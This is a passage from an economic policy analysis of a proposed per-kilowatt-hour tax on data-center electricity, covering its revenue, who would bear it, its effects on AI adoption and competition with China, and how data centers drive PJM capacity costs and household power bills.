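| 0.1 cents | $8.8 million | 0.1% | $0.18 billion |
| 1 cent | $87.6 million | 1% | $1.76 billion |
| 10 cents | $876 million | 10% | $17.6 billion |

The tax looks small next to the total cost of AI computing because electricity is a modest part of that cost. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a data center with a gigawatt of server power costs $44 billion to build, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Twenty years of the one-cent tax would equal about 4 percent of the construction cost. The tax looks much larger as a share of the power bill. The National Taxpayers Union, an advocacy group that favors low taxes, cites an average electricity price of 14.46 cents per kilowatt-hour in the ten states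 with the most data centers. A one-cent tax would raise that price by 7 percent, and a ten-cent tax would raise it by 69 percent. The percentages would be higher for large users, who usually pay less than the average. Opponents will probably compare the tax to the power bill and supporters will probably compare it to total cost, which is the better guide to whether companies will build data centers.

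### What it would raise

Salinas's office projects that her tax would raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. At one cent per kilowatt-hour, that implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours, which is what Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers used in 2023. Consumption has grown since then, so the projection is probably too low for 2026. The laboratory expected data centers to use 325 billion to 580 billion kilowatt-hours by 2028, on which a one-cent tax would raise $3.3 billion to $5.8 billion. But companies could deduct the excise from their taxable profits. Congress's official scorekeepers usually subtract about a quarter from an excise tax's estimated revenue for this reason.

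These sums are small compared with the cost of the programs Warren lists. In 2020 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that several versions of single-payer health insurance would raise federal health spending by $1.5 trillion to $3 trillion in 2030. Raising even $1.5 trillion from 176 billion kilowatt-hours would require a tax of about $8.50 per kilowatt-hour, nearly sixty times the price of the electricity. A ten-cent tax could pay for a smaller program, such as President Biden's plan for two free years of community college, which would have cost $109 billion over a decade. But ten cents is the rate at which builders would start to cancel or move projects, so the tax would raise less than the $17.6 billion in the table.

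A tax of about one cent probably wouldn't deter most investment, but it would raise less than a thousandth of the federal budget. A higher rate would raise more, but Albrecht adds that the damage from a tax grows with the square of its rate. The damage comes from people giving up uses that were worth more than they cost. If the rate doubles, people give up about twice as many of these uses and lose about twice as much on each, so the damage is about four times as great. Going from one cent to ten would then multiply the damage by about a hundred and the revenue by less than ten. This rule is approximate and works best for small taxes, but it explains why economists dislike high rates on a narrow base.

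The excise could provide only a small part of Warren's funding. Even Anton Korinek, an economist who takes the risk of mass job loss seriously, said in a remark quoted by Albrecht that a tax on computing would raise "a little bit of money" without a significant impact. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings similarly wrote in August that a specific tax on AI would probably do "far less than its supporters hope," according to Leddy.

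Yancey (2026) writes in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, an opinion column in Cardinal News, that Virginia's revenue, though small, helps lower health insurance costs for 200,000 residents. Yancey warns that the arrangement could give the state a financial interest in having more data centers built, which City Journal would welcome. The Salinas bill would instead divide its revenue equally among conservation, affordable housing, hazardous waste cleanup, highways, and loan guarantees for energy projects, none of which is on Warren's list.

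### Who ends up poorer

Ramzanali's catalog lists the payers of data-center taxes as operators, owners, investors and cloud providers, meaning those who send in the money. Economists use "tax incidence" to describe who ends up poorer because of a tax, which can be someone who is never billed for it. "Pass-through" is the share of the tax that sellers recover by raising prices.

In a competitive market, how much of a tax sellers pass on to customers depends on how easily each side can change the amount it buys or sells. If a 1 percent price increase leads sellers to supply S percent more and buyers to purchase D percent less, buyers bear roughly S / (S + D) of a small tax. Suppose D is 1. Over the next year, S might be only 0.2, because data centers already exist and new ones take time to build, so customers would bear about 17 percent of the tax. Over ten years, investors can build more or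 fewer data centers, so S might be 5, and customers would bear about 83 percent. These values are invented, but the standard result is that the burden shifts from owners to customers over time.

The tax later shifts to customers because investors finance fewer data centers until computing becomes expensive enough to restore their usual return. In the long run, cloud customers may therefore pay most of the tax that Warren wants to place on trillion-dollar companies. If the operator passed on the whole tax and nothing else, a bank or hospital that rents computing power would pay about 1 percent more under a one-cent tax and 10 percent more under a ten-cent tax.

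Who would pay also depends on market power. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have most of the world's cloud business, and a company with little competition already charges about as much as it profitably can. In the simplest textbook case, a monopolist passes half of a tax on to its customers. Under other assumptions about demand, a monopolist can raise prices by more than the tax, so concentration alone doesn't guarantee that shareholders will pay.

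Suppliers could also bear part of the tax. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, earns very large margins and could cut its prices if its customers became less willing to pay. A discount of only about 1.5 percent on the $30 billion of hardware in a gigawatt site would cover the one-cent tax for five years. But Nvidia has little reason to offer one while buyers are competing for every chip it can make.

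Albrecht, like Michel, thinks workers would lose as companies invest less. He adds that the loss grows as capital becomes easier to move or to substitute for labor. This argument is stronger for a tax on all capital than for one on data centers, because an investor who decides against a data center may put the money into an American warehouse or factory, where it also raises workers' productivity. The argument also assumes that AI makes workers more valuable on the whole. If AI mostly replaces them, having slightly less of it could raise some wages. That is why Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate whom Albrecht quotes, calls the tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation."

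Both sides' arguments therefore depend on how much of the tax data-center owners pass on to customers. If owners absorb it, Warren gets the result she wants and users of AI hardly notice. If customers pay it, City Journal is right that it is a tax on using AI, and it mostly misses the companies Warren meant to tax. How customers would respond is a question about adoption, but the amount at stake is small, since a one-cent tax would add a dollar to a $100 computing bill.

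### The case against taxing what businesses buy

Albrecht's main objection comes from a theorem that economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. They showed that, under certain conditions, a government that needs revenue should tax what households buy and earn, and should not tax sales between businesses.

Suppose an insurer can process a claim with $9 of computing or $10 of clerical work. A 20 percent tax on computing raises its cost to $10.80, so the insurer uses clerks. The economy spends $10 on a $9 job, and the government collects nothing. If the government had instead taxed the insurance policy by $1, the insurer would still have used computing, and the government would have collected $1. Diamond and Mirrlees proved more generally that whenever a tax leads businesses to produce inefficiently, the government can remove it, adjust the taxes on final goods so that households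 face the same prices as before, and have resources left over.

Albrecht thinks taxing computing is a very bad idea because it is used in drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection. He cites Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who compare such a tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution." But how much harm the tax would do depends on the rate. At one cent per kilowatt-hour, computing costs would rise by about 1 percent, and the insurer's $9 cost would become $9.09. The insurer would change its method only if the two options were already within nine cents of each other.

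The theorem also assumes that the government can tax every final good and every kind of income at whatever rate it likes. But the federal government has no general sales tax, and it can't set a separate rate for the wages of clerks whom AI replaces. When Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning dropped the assumption that a government can tax each kind of worker differently, they found that the best policy included a tax on robots of a few percent at most. Their result gives some support to a low tax on automation but none to a high one.

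The theorem is also limited because it describes the best possible tax system and does not rank small changes to a bad one. The tax penalty on hiring, which Warren complains about, already pushes the insurer toward computing, and a modest tax on computing could offset some of that. Albrecht, citing the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, accepts that the imbalance exists, but he would correct it directly before creating a new tax. His remedy is more precise, since the excise does not cover most machines and applies even to data centers that replace no workers.

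He also cites a 1980s result by Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd that the best long-run tax on capital is zero. This supports his case less than he suggests, because Ludwig Straub and Werning later showed that the conclusion fails in some versions of the original models.

### Pollution and unusual profits

Economists who accept the Diamond-Mirrlees argument still make an exception for activities that harm other people. The standard remedy, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, is a tax equal to the harm done by one more unit. A modern gas plant emits about 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency put the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide at $190, or almost eight cents per kilowatt-hour of gas power. An older federal estimate of $51 a ton implies about two cents. A one-cent tax is less than the climate damage from gas power under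 either estimate.

TaxProf Blog defends Virginia's tax on these grounds and calls electricity a reasonable proxy for the harm that data centers do to their neighbors. But the proxy is crude, because the tax is the same whether the power comes from a solar farm or a diesel generator, and a steel mill next door pays no tax on the same power. A charge on emissions would target the harm more precisely and reward operators for buying cleaner power. In any case, Warren doesn't present the excise as a pollution tax.

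Albrecht applies Pigou's argument in reverse. Companies that use AI may discover things that benefit others, and what is learned from making each generation of chips may make the next one cheaper. If those benefits are large enough, computing should be subsidized rather than taxed. He doesn't press this argument, because some of the learning may stay within Nvidia and because he distrusts arguments that assert whatever side effect suits the speaker. He claims only that the side effects don't clearly justify a tax, which is fair.

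The other exception concerns profits above a normal return, which is the minimum that investors need to build. Taxing only the excess does not affect whether they build. The Diamond-Mirrlees theorem assumes that the government already taxes such profits away, or that none exist. Warren could say that her excise captures some of the excess profit that scarce permits and grid connections may create.

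An excise on electricity is a clumsy way to tax excess profit. Imagine two one-gigawatt sites that each cost $8.5 billion a year, including a normal return. One earns $10 billion and the other $8.6 billion, so their excess profits are $1.5 billion and $100 million. A tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour would take $87.6 million from each, which is about 6 percent of the stronger site's excess profit and about 88 percent of the weaker's. Both would still be worth building, but at ten cents nobody would build the weaker site. A 20 percent tax on excess profit would collect $300 million from the stronger site and $20 million from the weaker, and both would still be worth building. The excise's one practical advantage is that a government can measure electricity use more easily than a company's normal return.

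### Two earlier experiments

In its March 2023 budget, the Biden administration proposed a tax similar to Warren's on cryptocurrency miners, whose computers earn digital coins by solving puzzles. The tax would have started at 10 percent of what miners spent on electricity and risen to 30 percent in the third year. Miners with their own power plants would have paid it on an estimate of their electricity costs. White House economists expected the tax to raise $3.5 billion over ten years, but Congress never passed it.

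Under the proposed 30 percent tax, a miner paying four cents per kilowatt-hour would have owed 1.2 cents in tax, and one paying ten cents would have owed three. A fixed charge per kilowatt-hour would have been the same for both. The case for taxing mining was easier to make than the case for taxing AI. Electricity is the main running cost of mining, so the tax would have been a heavy burden. The administration's economists accepted this because they thought mining caused pollution and higher power prices while doing little for local economies. AI has more uses, and hardware makes up most of its cost. The proposal is therefore useful as a model for writing such a tax, but not for predicting how AI companies would respond.

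Sweden has tried a larger tax. In 2017 it cut its electricity tax for data centers by 97 percent, to half an öre per kilowatt-hour, a small fraction of a U.S. cent. It withdrew the discount in July 2023, when the standard rate was more than 35 öre, or over three cents. The increase was about three times the tax Salinas proposes. Even so, Microsoft announced in June 2024 that it would invest 33.7 billion kronor, about $3.2 billion, in cloud and AI infrastructure there. One announcement can't show how much investment Sweden lost, and the country's cheap hydroelectric power makes the tax easier to bear, but a tax of three cents didn't close Sweden to data centers.

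### What data centers already pay

Loudoun County, Virginia, outside Washington, has the world's largest concentration of data centers and taxes them heavily. Its annual tax on property such as data-center equipment is $4.15 per $100 of assessed value, according to the Blue Ridge Leader, a local newspaper. The Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026) projects that data centers will provide 45 percent of all local tax revenue in fiscal 2027 and 69 percent of its growth. The county expects $1.3 billion from data centers this year, according to Sowers's *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (2026).

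Computers lose value quickly, so suppose the equipment in a gigawatt site has an average assessed value over five years of 30 percent of its $30 billion price. Loudoun County would collect about $374 million a year, or more than four cents per kilowatt-hour, before any tax on the land and building. Companies kept building there anyway. This is good evidence that an energy excise of one cent per kilowatt-hour would not stop them, although Loudoun also has excellent network connections and nearby customers that most counties lack.

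Virginia is much more generous. It exempts data centers from sales tax on much of their equipment, and in June lawmakers kept the exemption through 2035 as part of the deal that created the electricity tax. At northern Virginia's 6 percent rate, a company buying $30 billion in hardware would save $1.8 billion, or $360 million a year if the equipment lasts five years. That is almost as much as Loudoun County would collect in property tax in the example above, though most of the lost sales tax would have gone to the state.

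Virginia's exemption was worth nearly $2 billion statewide in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Law. Sowers reports that opponents say such exemptions cost much more than the property taxes bring in. The AI Now Institute's *Repeal Tax Subsidies Given to AI Firms and Data Center Speculators* argues that state and local exemptions take money from public schools in particular, because property taxes are the largest source of school funding. That argument fits places that waive property taxes, but it doesn't fit Loudoun well, since the county collects its property tax and this year gave its schools the full $105 million increase they requested.

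How much the exemption costs depends on whether the data centers would have come without it. In 2019 Virginia's legislative auditors estimated that 90 percent of the investment by companies using the exemption would have gone elsewhere without it. Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute, whom Leddy quotes, predicts that "these data centers will be built without all the subsidies." Both could be right, because Virginia's tax break may decide whether a company builds there or in Ohio, even if state tax breaks together have little effect on how much it builds in total.

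TaxProf Blog estimates that Virginia's exemption costs the state about three times as much revenue as the electricity tax can raise, and describes the compromise as "essentially what industry lobbyists asked for." Data centers in Virginia therefore still pay less than they would if the state had ended the exemption and not taxed their electricity. If companies keep building them there, it will show that they will accept an excise of 1.1 cents when it comes with a tax break worth about three times as much. Warren, by contrast, would combine her excise with higher corporate taxes.

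## Would the tax slow the spread of AI?

City Journal's objection holds only if a tax on data-center power would keep a significant number of people and firms from using AI. The tax could do that by raising prices enough that users cut back, or by leading companies to build too few data centers to meet demand. How much either would matter depends on what else is limiting adoption.

### How far AI has spread

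The share of American businesses with employees that use AI rose from 17.3 percent to 25.0 percent in the year that ended on November 1, 2026, according to the running table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The figures come from a Census Bureau survey that asks a large sample of firms every two weeks whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks.

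The figures can't be compared with those from earlier years, because until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". It changed the wording again this October, after an executive order, and now asks firms about "Super Intelligence" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The new name has made little visible difference so far. The figure was 24.6 percent in the last survey before the change and 24.2 percent in the first one after it.

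Firms are adopting AI slightly faster than they expected to. Between December and May, 20 to 23 percent of them thought they would be using it within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). These figures are somewhat uncertain because only about a tenth of the businesses in the sample responded last winter, though that still left about 117,000 to study (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 2026).

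Measures that count workers instead of firms are much higher. At the end of 2025, when 18 percent of firms used AI, about 41 percent of workers used generative AI on the job, and 78 percent of the labor force worked at a firm that had adopted AI. Allen (2026), in the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, attributes most of the gap to firm size. More than half of American firms have fewer than five employees, while firms with at least 250 employees make up less than 1 percent of firms but employ more than half of the workforce. Those large firms are also the most likely to use AI. By early October, 40.7 percent of them used it, compared with 21.1 percent of firms with five to nine employees.

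More than half of the businesses in the spending records of Ramp, a corporate-card company, paid for an AI product in September 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American business, and the figure does not count free tools or AI features inside other software.

Ipsos reported in *Half of Americans report using AI services* (April 2026) that half of Americans had used an AI service in the past week. Frequent use is growing especially fast. Edelman found in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share of adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8 percent in March to 19 percent in August.

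Most business use of AI is still limited. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four rich countries for *Firm Data on AI*. They found that 69 percent of the firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. In the United States, 57 percent of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer parts of the business, according to Bonney and colleagues. AI could still spread to the many firms that don't use it, and those that do could use it for much more.

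### What holds adoption back

Last winter the Census Bureau asked businesses that had no plans to use AI why they didn't. In North Carolina, 63 percent said it did not apply to their business. Lack of knowledge and worries about privacy or security came next, at 22 percent each, and 13 percent thought the technology was not mature enough. *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using AI* (Smith 2026) reports that only 7 percent called it too expensive. The state's adoption rates are close to the national average, so these answers are probably a fair guide to the rest of the country.

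Businesses with no plans to use AI made up 56 percent of all businesses in the state, and 7 percent of them mentioned cost, so cost put off only about 4 percent of the total. A tax would not deter those businesses, since they have already decided against AI. It would deter firms that now find AI barely worth the money. The survey didn't count those firms, but if price were a common obstacle, more of the businesses with no plans to use AI would presumably have mentioned it.

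Some firms may have answered "not applicable" because of price. A roofer who thinks AI would save an hour a month might call it irrelevant at $20 a month and useful at $2. But several chatbots have free versions, which many of these firms don't use either. The North Carolina Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* interprets the answers the same way, and identifies lack of awareness and lack of perceived relevance as larger obstacles than affordability.

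Broader evidence from Europe points in a similar direction. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared adoption across 24 industries in 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025. Adoption was lower where more firms reported "mismatch" obstacles, meaning that they lacked data or expertise, had systems that were incompatible with AI, or saw no use for it. This link grew stronger over the period, while the link between adoption and complaints about cost grew weaker. Industries that had invested more in training and good management used AI more. These findings fit Ding's emphasis on skills better than City Journal's emphasis on power plants and capital.

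The study also partly supports the magazine. AI adoption was lower where digital markets were heavily regulated and, in industries with high staff turnover, where rules on hiring and firing were strict. It was also lower where rules limited competition among suppliers of services such as energy and communications. The economists suggest that high energy costs may be one reason for this last result, but they did not test those costs separately. They also warn that cause and effect may run both ways, because a firm may notice its skills shortage only after it starts using AI.

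A firm that wants to expand its use of AI has expenses besides computing. It may need new software, cleaner records and staff who know how to check the results. Banks find much of this hard to accept as collateral, so firms may have to fund it themselves, according to Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026). In North Carolina, 63 percent of the businesses that use AI had changed nothing in their operations to accommodate it, and 16 percent had trained their staff. Those that changed nothing resemble the factory owners in Paul David's history who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor and left the rest of the building as it was.

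Employees who have AI tools at work don't necessarily use them, either. In February, 41 percent of employees told Gallup that their organization had brought in AI tools. But nearly half of the workers who don't use AI have ethical objections or concerns about privacy and security, according to *Why your employees aren't using AI* (Jones, 2026). An employee whose company pays for the software would not notice a tax on it.

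Americans who avoid chatbots altogether give similar reasons. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Why don’t people use chatbots?*, found that 60 percent of them named lack of interest as a major reason, 54 percent named privacy and 45 percent named doubts about accuracy. The survey didn't include price among its five possible reasons, so we don't know how many people would have chosen it. AI use does rise with income. In June 2025, 77 percent of households earning at least $150,000 had used AI in the past two months, compared with 40 percent of those earning under $25,000, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026). But people with high incomes are also more likely to have office jobs and degrees, which are associated with AI use even when the AI is free.

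Having data centers at home matters less to AI adoption than City Journal suggests, because people can use AI that runs in another country. The United States has far more data centers than any other country, yet it ranked only 21st in Microsoft's estimates of AI use for early 2026, which are cited in *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion* (Culbreth, 2026). Microsoft estimated that about 31 percent of working-age Americans were using generative AI, compared with 70 percent in the United Arab Emirates. But the whole world shares one pool of computing, so a tax that shrank the American part of it could raise prices everywhere.

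City Journal could reply that all these surveys describe AI at today's prices, which investors subsidize. OpenAI and Anthropic were still unprofitable this fall. If they eventually have to charge much more, many customers will be closer to giving up AI, and a tax would lead some of them to quit. Price could therefore matter later, but this also suggests that the companies' own pricing decisions will matter far more than a 1 percent increase in the cost of computing.

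### From the power bill to the price of an answer

A one-gigawatt data center paying seven cents per kilowatt-hour would spend about $613 million a year on electricity, roughly 7 percent of the $8.5 billion that Epoch AI estimates such a site costs in total. Electricity makes up an even smaller share of the price customers pay, because that price must also cover researchers, salespeople and the AI company's other expenses.

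The effect on users is easier to see in terms of what they buy. In 2025 an Nvidia H100, then a common AI chip, rented for about $2 an hour and drew roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power. Google estimated that a typical text prompt to its Gemini chatbot used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity. A large training run might draw 100 megawatts for 100 days, which would cost about $233 million at Epoch AI's rate.

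| | Electricity used | Tax at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Tax at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour on a $2-an-hour chip | 1.4 kilowatt-hours | 1.4 cents | 14 cents |
| A million short chatbot prompts | 240 kilowatt-hours | $2.40 | $24 |
| A $233 million training run | 240 million kilowatt-hours | $2.4 million | $24 million |

An AI agent that works on a software project for hours can use thousands of times as much electricity as a short prompt. The tax rises in proportion to the computing, so it would still equal about 1 percent of the cost of the computing under a one-cent tax and 10 percent under a ten-cent tax.

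Prices have been falling fast enough to make these amounts small by comparison. Stanford's 2025 AI Index compared the cheapest models that could match GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on a standard test of knowledge. The price for a million tokens fell from $20 in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, or about nineteenfold a year. If the decline slowed to tenfold a year, a one-cent tax would delay any given price by about a day and a half, and a ten-cent tax by about two weeks.

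That comparison slightly understates the tax's burden. Many firms want the newest model, and its price may not have fallen. Firms also use more tokens per task as they give AI longer jobs, so their total bills can rise even as the price of a token falls sharply. For a software company that spends $10 million a year on AI, a 10 percent increase would add $1 million, which its managers would certainly notice.

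In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), the economists Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin, Nadav Tadelis and Sida Peng estimated that a 1 percent price increase reduces customers' use by slightly more than 1 percent in the short run. On that estimate, a one-cent tax would reduce use by about 1 percent, and a ten-cent tax by about 10 percent. The effect could be smaller, because some customers probably respond to a price increase by switching models, and a tax on all data centers would give them less reason to switch. It could also be larger over several years, as firms redesign their products around the cost of computing.

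These estimates cover customers who already buy AI by the token. They are little help in predicting the behavior of a roofer who has never tried AI, or of people with flat monthly subscriptions, who pay nothing extra for another question. Price therefore probably affects how much heavy users buy more than it affects who uses AI. City Journal's argument is stronger for heavy use than for adoption, but the official surveys can't test it there because they mostly count users. Allen calls for more research on the price and quantity of tokens, and notes that a few fields such as software engineering might buy enough of them to justify the industry's investment.

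### Existing sites, new sites and training

An operator that already owns its chips will keep running them as long as they earn more than they cost to run. At seven cents per kilowatt-hour, the H100 in the table uses about 10 cents of electricity an hour. A one-cent tax would raise that to just over 11 cents, and a ten-cent tax to 24 cents, still far less than the $2 an hour the chip earns. The tax might lead operators to retire their oldest chips a little sooner, since those do less work for the same power and rent for less, but nearly all existing computing capacity would stay in use.

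A developer who hasn't built yet can still put the money elsewhere if the tax would take too much. A one-cent tax would stop only projects that were barely worth building, while a ten-cent tax could stop some reasonably good ones.

Investors would also have to guess at future rates, which gives the magazine a stronger argument than the one it makes. If they saw a one-in-five chance that Congress would soon raise a one-cent tax to ten cents, they would expect an average rate of 2.8 cents and plan as if a gigawatt site owed about $245 million a year instead of $88 million. They have some reason to worry, because Warren wants the tax to grow with AI's impact. Congress could reassure them by writing a maximum rate into the law, although a later Congress could remove it.

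Part of the excise would fall on training new models, and at some companies research and training have used most of the computing. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, and about $2 billion on running its models for customers. A tax on training would make the next model slightly more expensive to develop, so a company might run fewer experiments and release it a little later.

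Slower development of better models could slow the spread of AI, because better models attract new users and some jobs are impossible until a model is reliable enough to do them. But most firms use AI in only a few parts of their business and could use it much more with existing models. Congress could exempt training to protect research, though the same chips often both train and run models, and a utility meter doesn't show which they are doing.

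### When computing is scarce

City Journal thinks that energy, data centers and capital are likely to be the main constraints on AI. The industry's experience supports the first two. In November 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said his company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked powered buildings for them. Around the same time, the Korean manufacturer SK Hynix said it had already sold all the memory chips it would make in 2026. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the typical power plant completed in 2023 was finished nearly five years after its developer first asked to connect it to the grid.

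Scarcity of this kind makes a small tax less harmful. Imagine that grid connections allow companies to build 10 gigawatts of data centers a year, and that they would like to build 13. A one-cent tax reduces what they would like to build to 12.5, but they still build 10. The amount of computing and its price stay the same, and the owners pay the tax. At ten cents, companies might want to build only 9 gigawatts, and the tax would replace the grid as the limit. (All of these numbers are invented except the tax rates.)

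The tax's effect also depends on which input is scarce. If American grid connections are the limit, companies will use every one they can get, because a site with power is valuable even after tax. If the shortage is in chips or memory, manufacturers can ship those anywhere, so a tax in the United States could send a few chips to countries with spare power and no tax, though it wouldn't reduce the number of chips in the world.

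The magazine's best response is that the shortages will end. Once manufacturers have built new factories and utilities have added power lines, a tax that looked harmless would start to reduce construction and raise prices. Congress would probably keep the tax because it would be used to the revenue. This is a serious argument against a high permanent rate, but a much weaker one against a rate of one cent.

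### Moving abroad and competing with China

Distance is little obstacle to moving data centers abroad. A signal travels from New York to London and back in less than a tenth of a second, so most users wouldn't notice that a chatbot was running in Britain. Training is even easier to move, because no customer is waiting for an answer. Companies stay mostly because of the cost of delay, but also because of security, the need for a U.S. license to send advanced chips to some countries, and contracts or laws that require hospitals and government agencies to keep certain data at home. A one-cent tax is a small obstacle compared with any of these.

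If some data centers did leave the country, Washington would collect no tax on their electricity. That would hurt Warren's case more than it would slow the spread of AI, as long as other countries let Americans buy the computing power.

Senator Rounds appealed to competition with China when he warned that a tax would slow AI down and send it elsewhere. Many writers think that using AI widely matters more in that competition than building the best models. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) calls the competition a "diffusion marathon". Culbreth quotes Kyle Chan of Brookings, who thinks that China "is running a different kind of race" and points to delivery robots and robot waiters in its larger cities.

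If they are right, the tax matters less than its opponents suggest, because most of the obstacles to AI's spread are outside the data center. ChinaTalk's *How Diffusion Will Win The AI Race*, a Biden-era essay, blames unclear regulation and rigid government agencies, and proposes that officials map the rules that apply to AI so that Congress can find the unnecessary ones. City Journal would agree. Culbreth wants the government to offer subsidies and tax credits for consumer uses of AI and to build its own models for tasks such as filing taxes. An excise tax could help pay for these.

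A supporter of City Journal could point out that China is doing the opposite of what Warren proposes. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some Chinese local governments had cut power bills by as much as half for large data centers that used Chinese chips, partly because those chips need more electricity than Nvidia's to do the same work. It would be odd for the United States to tax an input that its main rival subsidizes. But Chinese companies' bigger problem has been getting enough good chips, and cheap power makes up for only part of that shortage.

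How much the tax could hurt a lab in the race to build the best models again depends on the rate. Under a one-cent tax, a lab with a fixed budget could buy about 1 percent less computing. If its computing doubles every year, that would set it back about five days. A ten-cent tax would set it back about seven weeks, which could matter if Chinese labs were only a few months behind.

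## Do data centers raise household power bills?

The increase of up to 267 percent in electricity costs that Warren cites in her op-ed was in wholesale prices, which utilities pay to power producers, not in household bills. Writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, McCullough (2026), in *How much have data centers increased electricity prices?*, traced the figure to a September 2025 Bloomberg analysis of wholesale prices at local pricing points on the grid. At some points near data centers, the price was 267 percent higher in April 2025 than in April 2020. PolitiFact rated the version of the claim that Warren posted in June "Mostly False". Her office pointed to CBS News and *Fortune* stories that had made the same mistake.

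Yale economist Kenneth Gillingham told McCullough that power supply makes up about 30 to 50 percent of a household's bill. The rest pays for transmission, local wires and taxes. If a utility passed on a 267 percent increase in full, the bill would rise by roughly 80 to 134 percent. Most households' bills would rise less than that, because utilities buy power across a wide area and sign many of their contracts in advance. Measuring from April 2020 also exaggerates the increase, because lockdowns had cut demand and natural gas, which often sets the wholesale price, cost about half what it did five years later.

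Even so, residential electricity costs rose by 42 percent nationwide over five years, according to the federal data that McCullough cites. Between March 2021 and March 2026, prices rose by 94 percent in Washington, D.C., 74 percent in Maryland and 73 percent in Maine. Washington and Maryland belong to PJM Interconnection, the grid that serves all or parts of 13 states, including Virginia, which has a huge cluster of data centers. Maine is outside PJM and has few data centers, so its increase needs another explanation.

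### How a data center changes other people's bills

In PJM, data centers affect household bills mainly through the capacity market, which pays power plants to promise to be available in a future year. PJM forecasts that year's highest demand, adds a reserve, and accepts offers from the cheapest upward until it has enough capacity. Every plant it accepts gets the same price.

In a hypothetical market, existing customers need 100 megawatts and the price is $100 per megawatt, so they pay $10,000. A data center then adds 5 megawatts of demand, which is more than the cheap plants can supply, and the price rises to $150 for everyone. The data center pays the full market price for its 5 megawatts, $750, but existing customers now pay $15,000 for the same 100 megawatts. The market for electricity itself works similarly, hour by hour.

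Data centers can also raise household bills by requiring new equipment. A utility that builds a substation or a power line recovers the cost from its customers over many years, plus a return for its shareholders. It can charge a data center for a substation that serves only that data center. The cost of a transmission line that serves a whole region is harder to divide, and the usual formulas predate customers of this size. In 2025 the Union of Concerned Scientists estimated that connecting data centers would cost PJM's customers more than $4 billion. If a data center never opens, or closes early, other customers may have to pay for the equipment built to serve it.

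Data centers can also lower bills, because much of a utility's cost does not depend on how much power it sells. For example, a utility with $1 billion a year in fixed costs and sales of 10 billion kilowatt-hours would need to charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover those costs. If a data center buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours and serving it adds $100 million in fixed costs, that charge can fall to 9.2 cents for everyone. If serving it adds $300 million, the charge rises to 10.8 cents. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a review by the consulting firm E3, cites a forecast that growth will take $8.50 a month off residential bills in Georgia from 2029 to 2031.

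Which effect is larger depends mostly on how much spare capacity the grid has. A utility with idle plants and half-used lines can take on a big customer cheaply. American electricity demand grew little between 2005 and 2025, according to a Columbia University literature review, *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*. PJM now has much less spare capacity. It expects peak summer demand to grow from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 in 2030, largely because of data centers. *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report from New Jersey's utility regulator, blames constraints outside the market for slowing the construction of new supply. That is close to City Journal's diagnosis, and it means faster permits would help households as well as AI companies.

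### What PJM's customers have paid

Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that monitors PJM's market, estimates that data centers account for $29.4 billion of the cost of the last four capacity auctions, according to the trade publication Utility Dive (2026).

| Delivery year starting in June | Total capacity cost | Part due to data centers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $14.6 billion | $9.3 billion | 64% |
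| 2026 | $16.2 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |
| All four | $63.6 billion | $29.4 billion | 46% |

(The first total and the whole 2026 row follow by arithmetic from the monitor's other figures.)

Of the $6.5 billion for 2027, about $6.2 billion came from forecasts of data centers that did not yet exist at the time of the December 2025 auction, Utility Dive reported, and some of them may never open. Critics of the utilities have also overstated this cost. The headline of the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026) puts the cost of unbuilt data centers at $47 billion over three years, but that was the price of all the capacity PJM bought. Forecasts of new data centers accounted for $21.3 billion of it.

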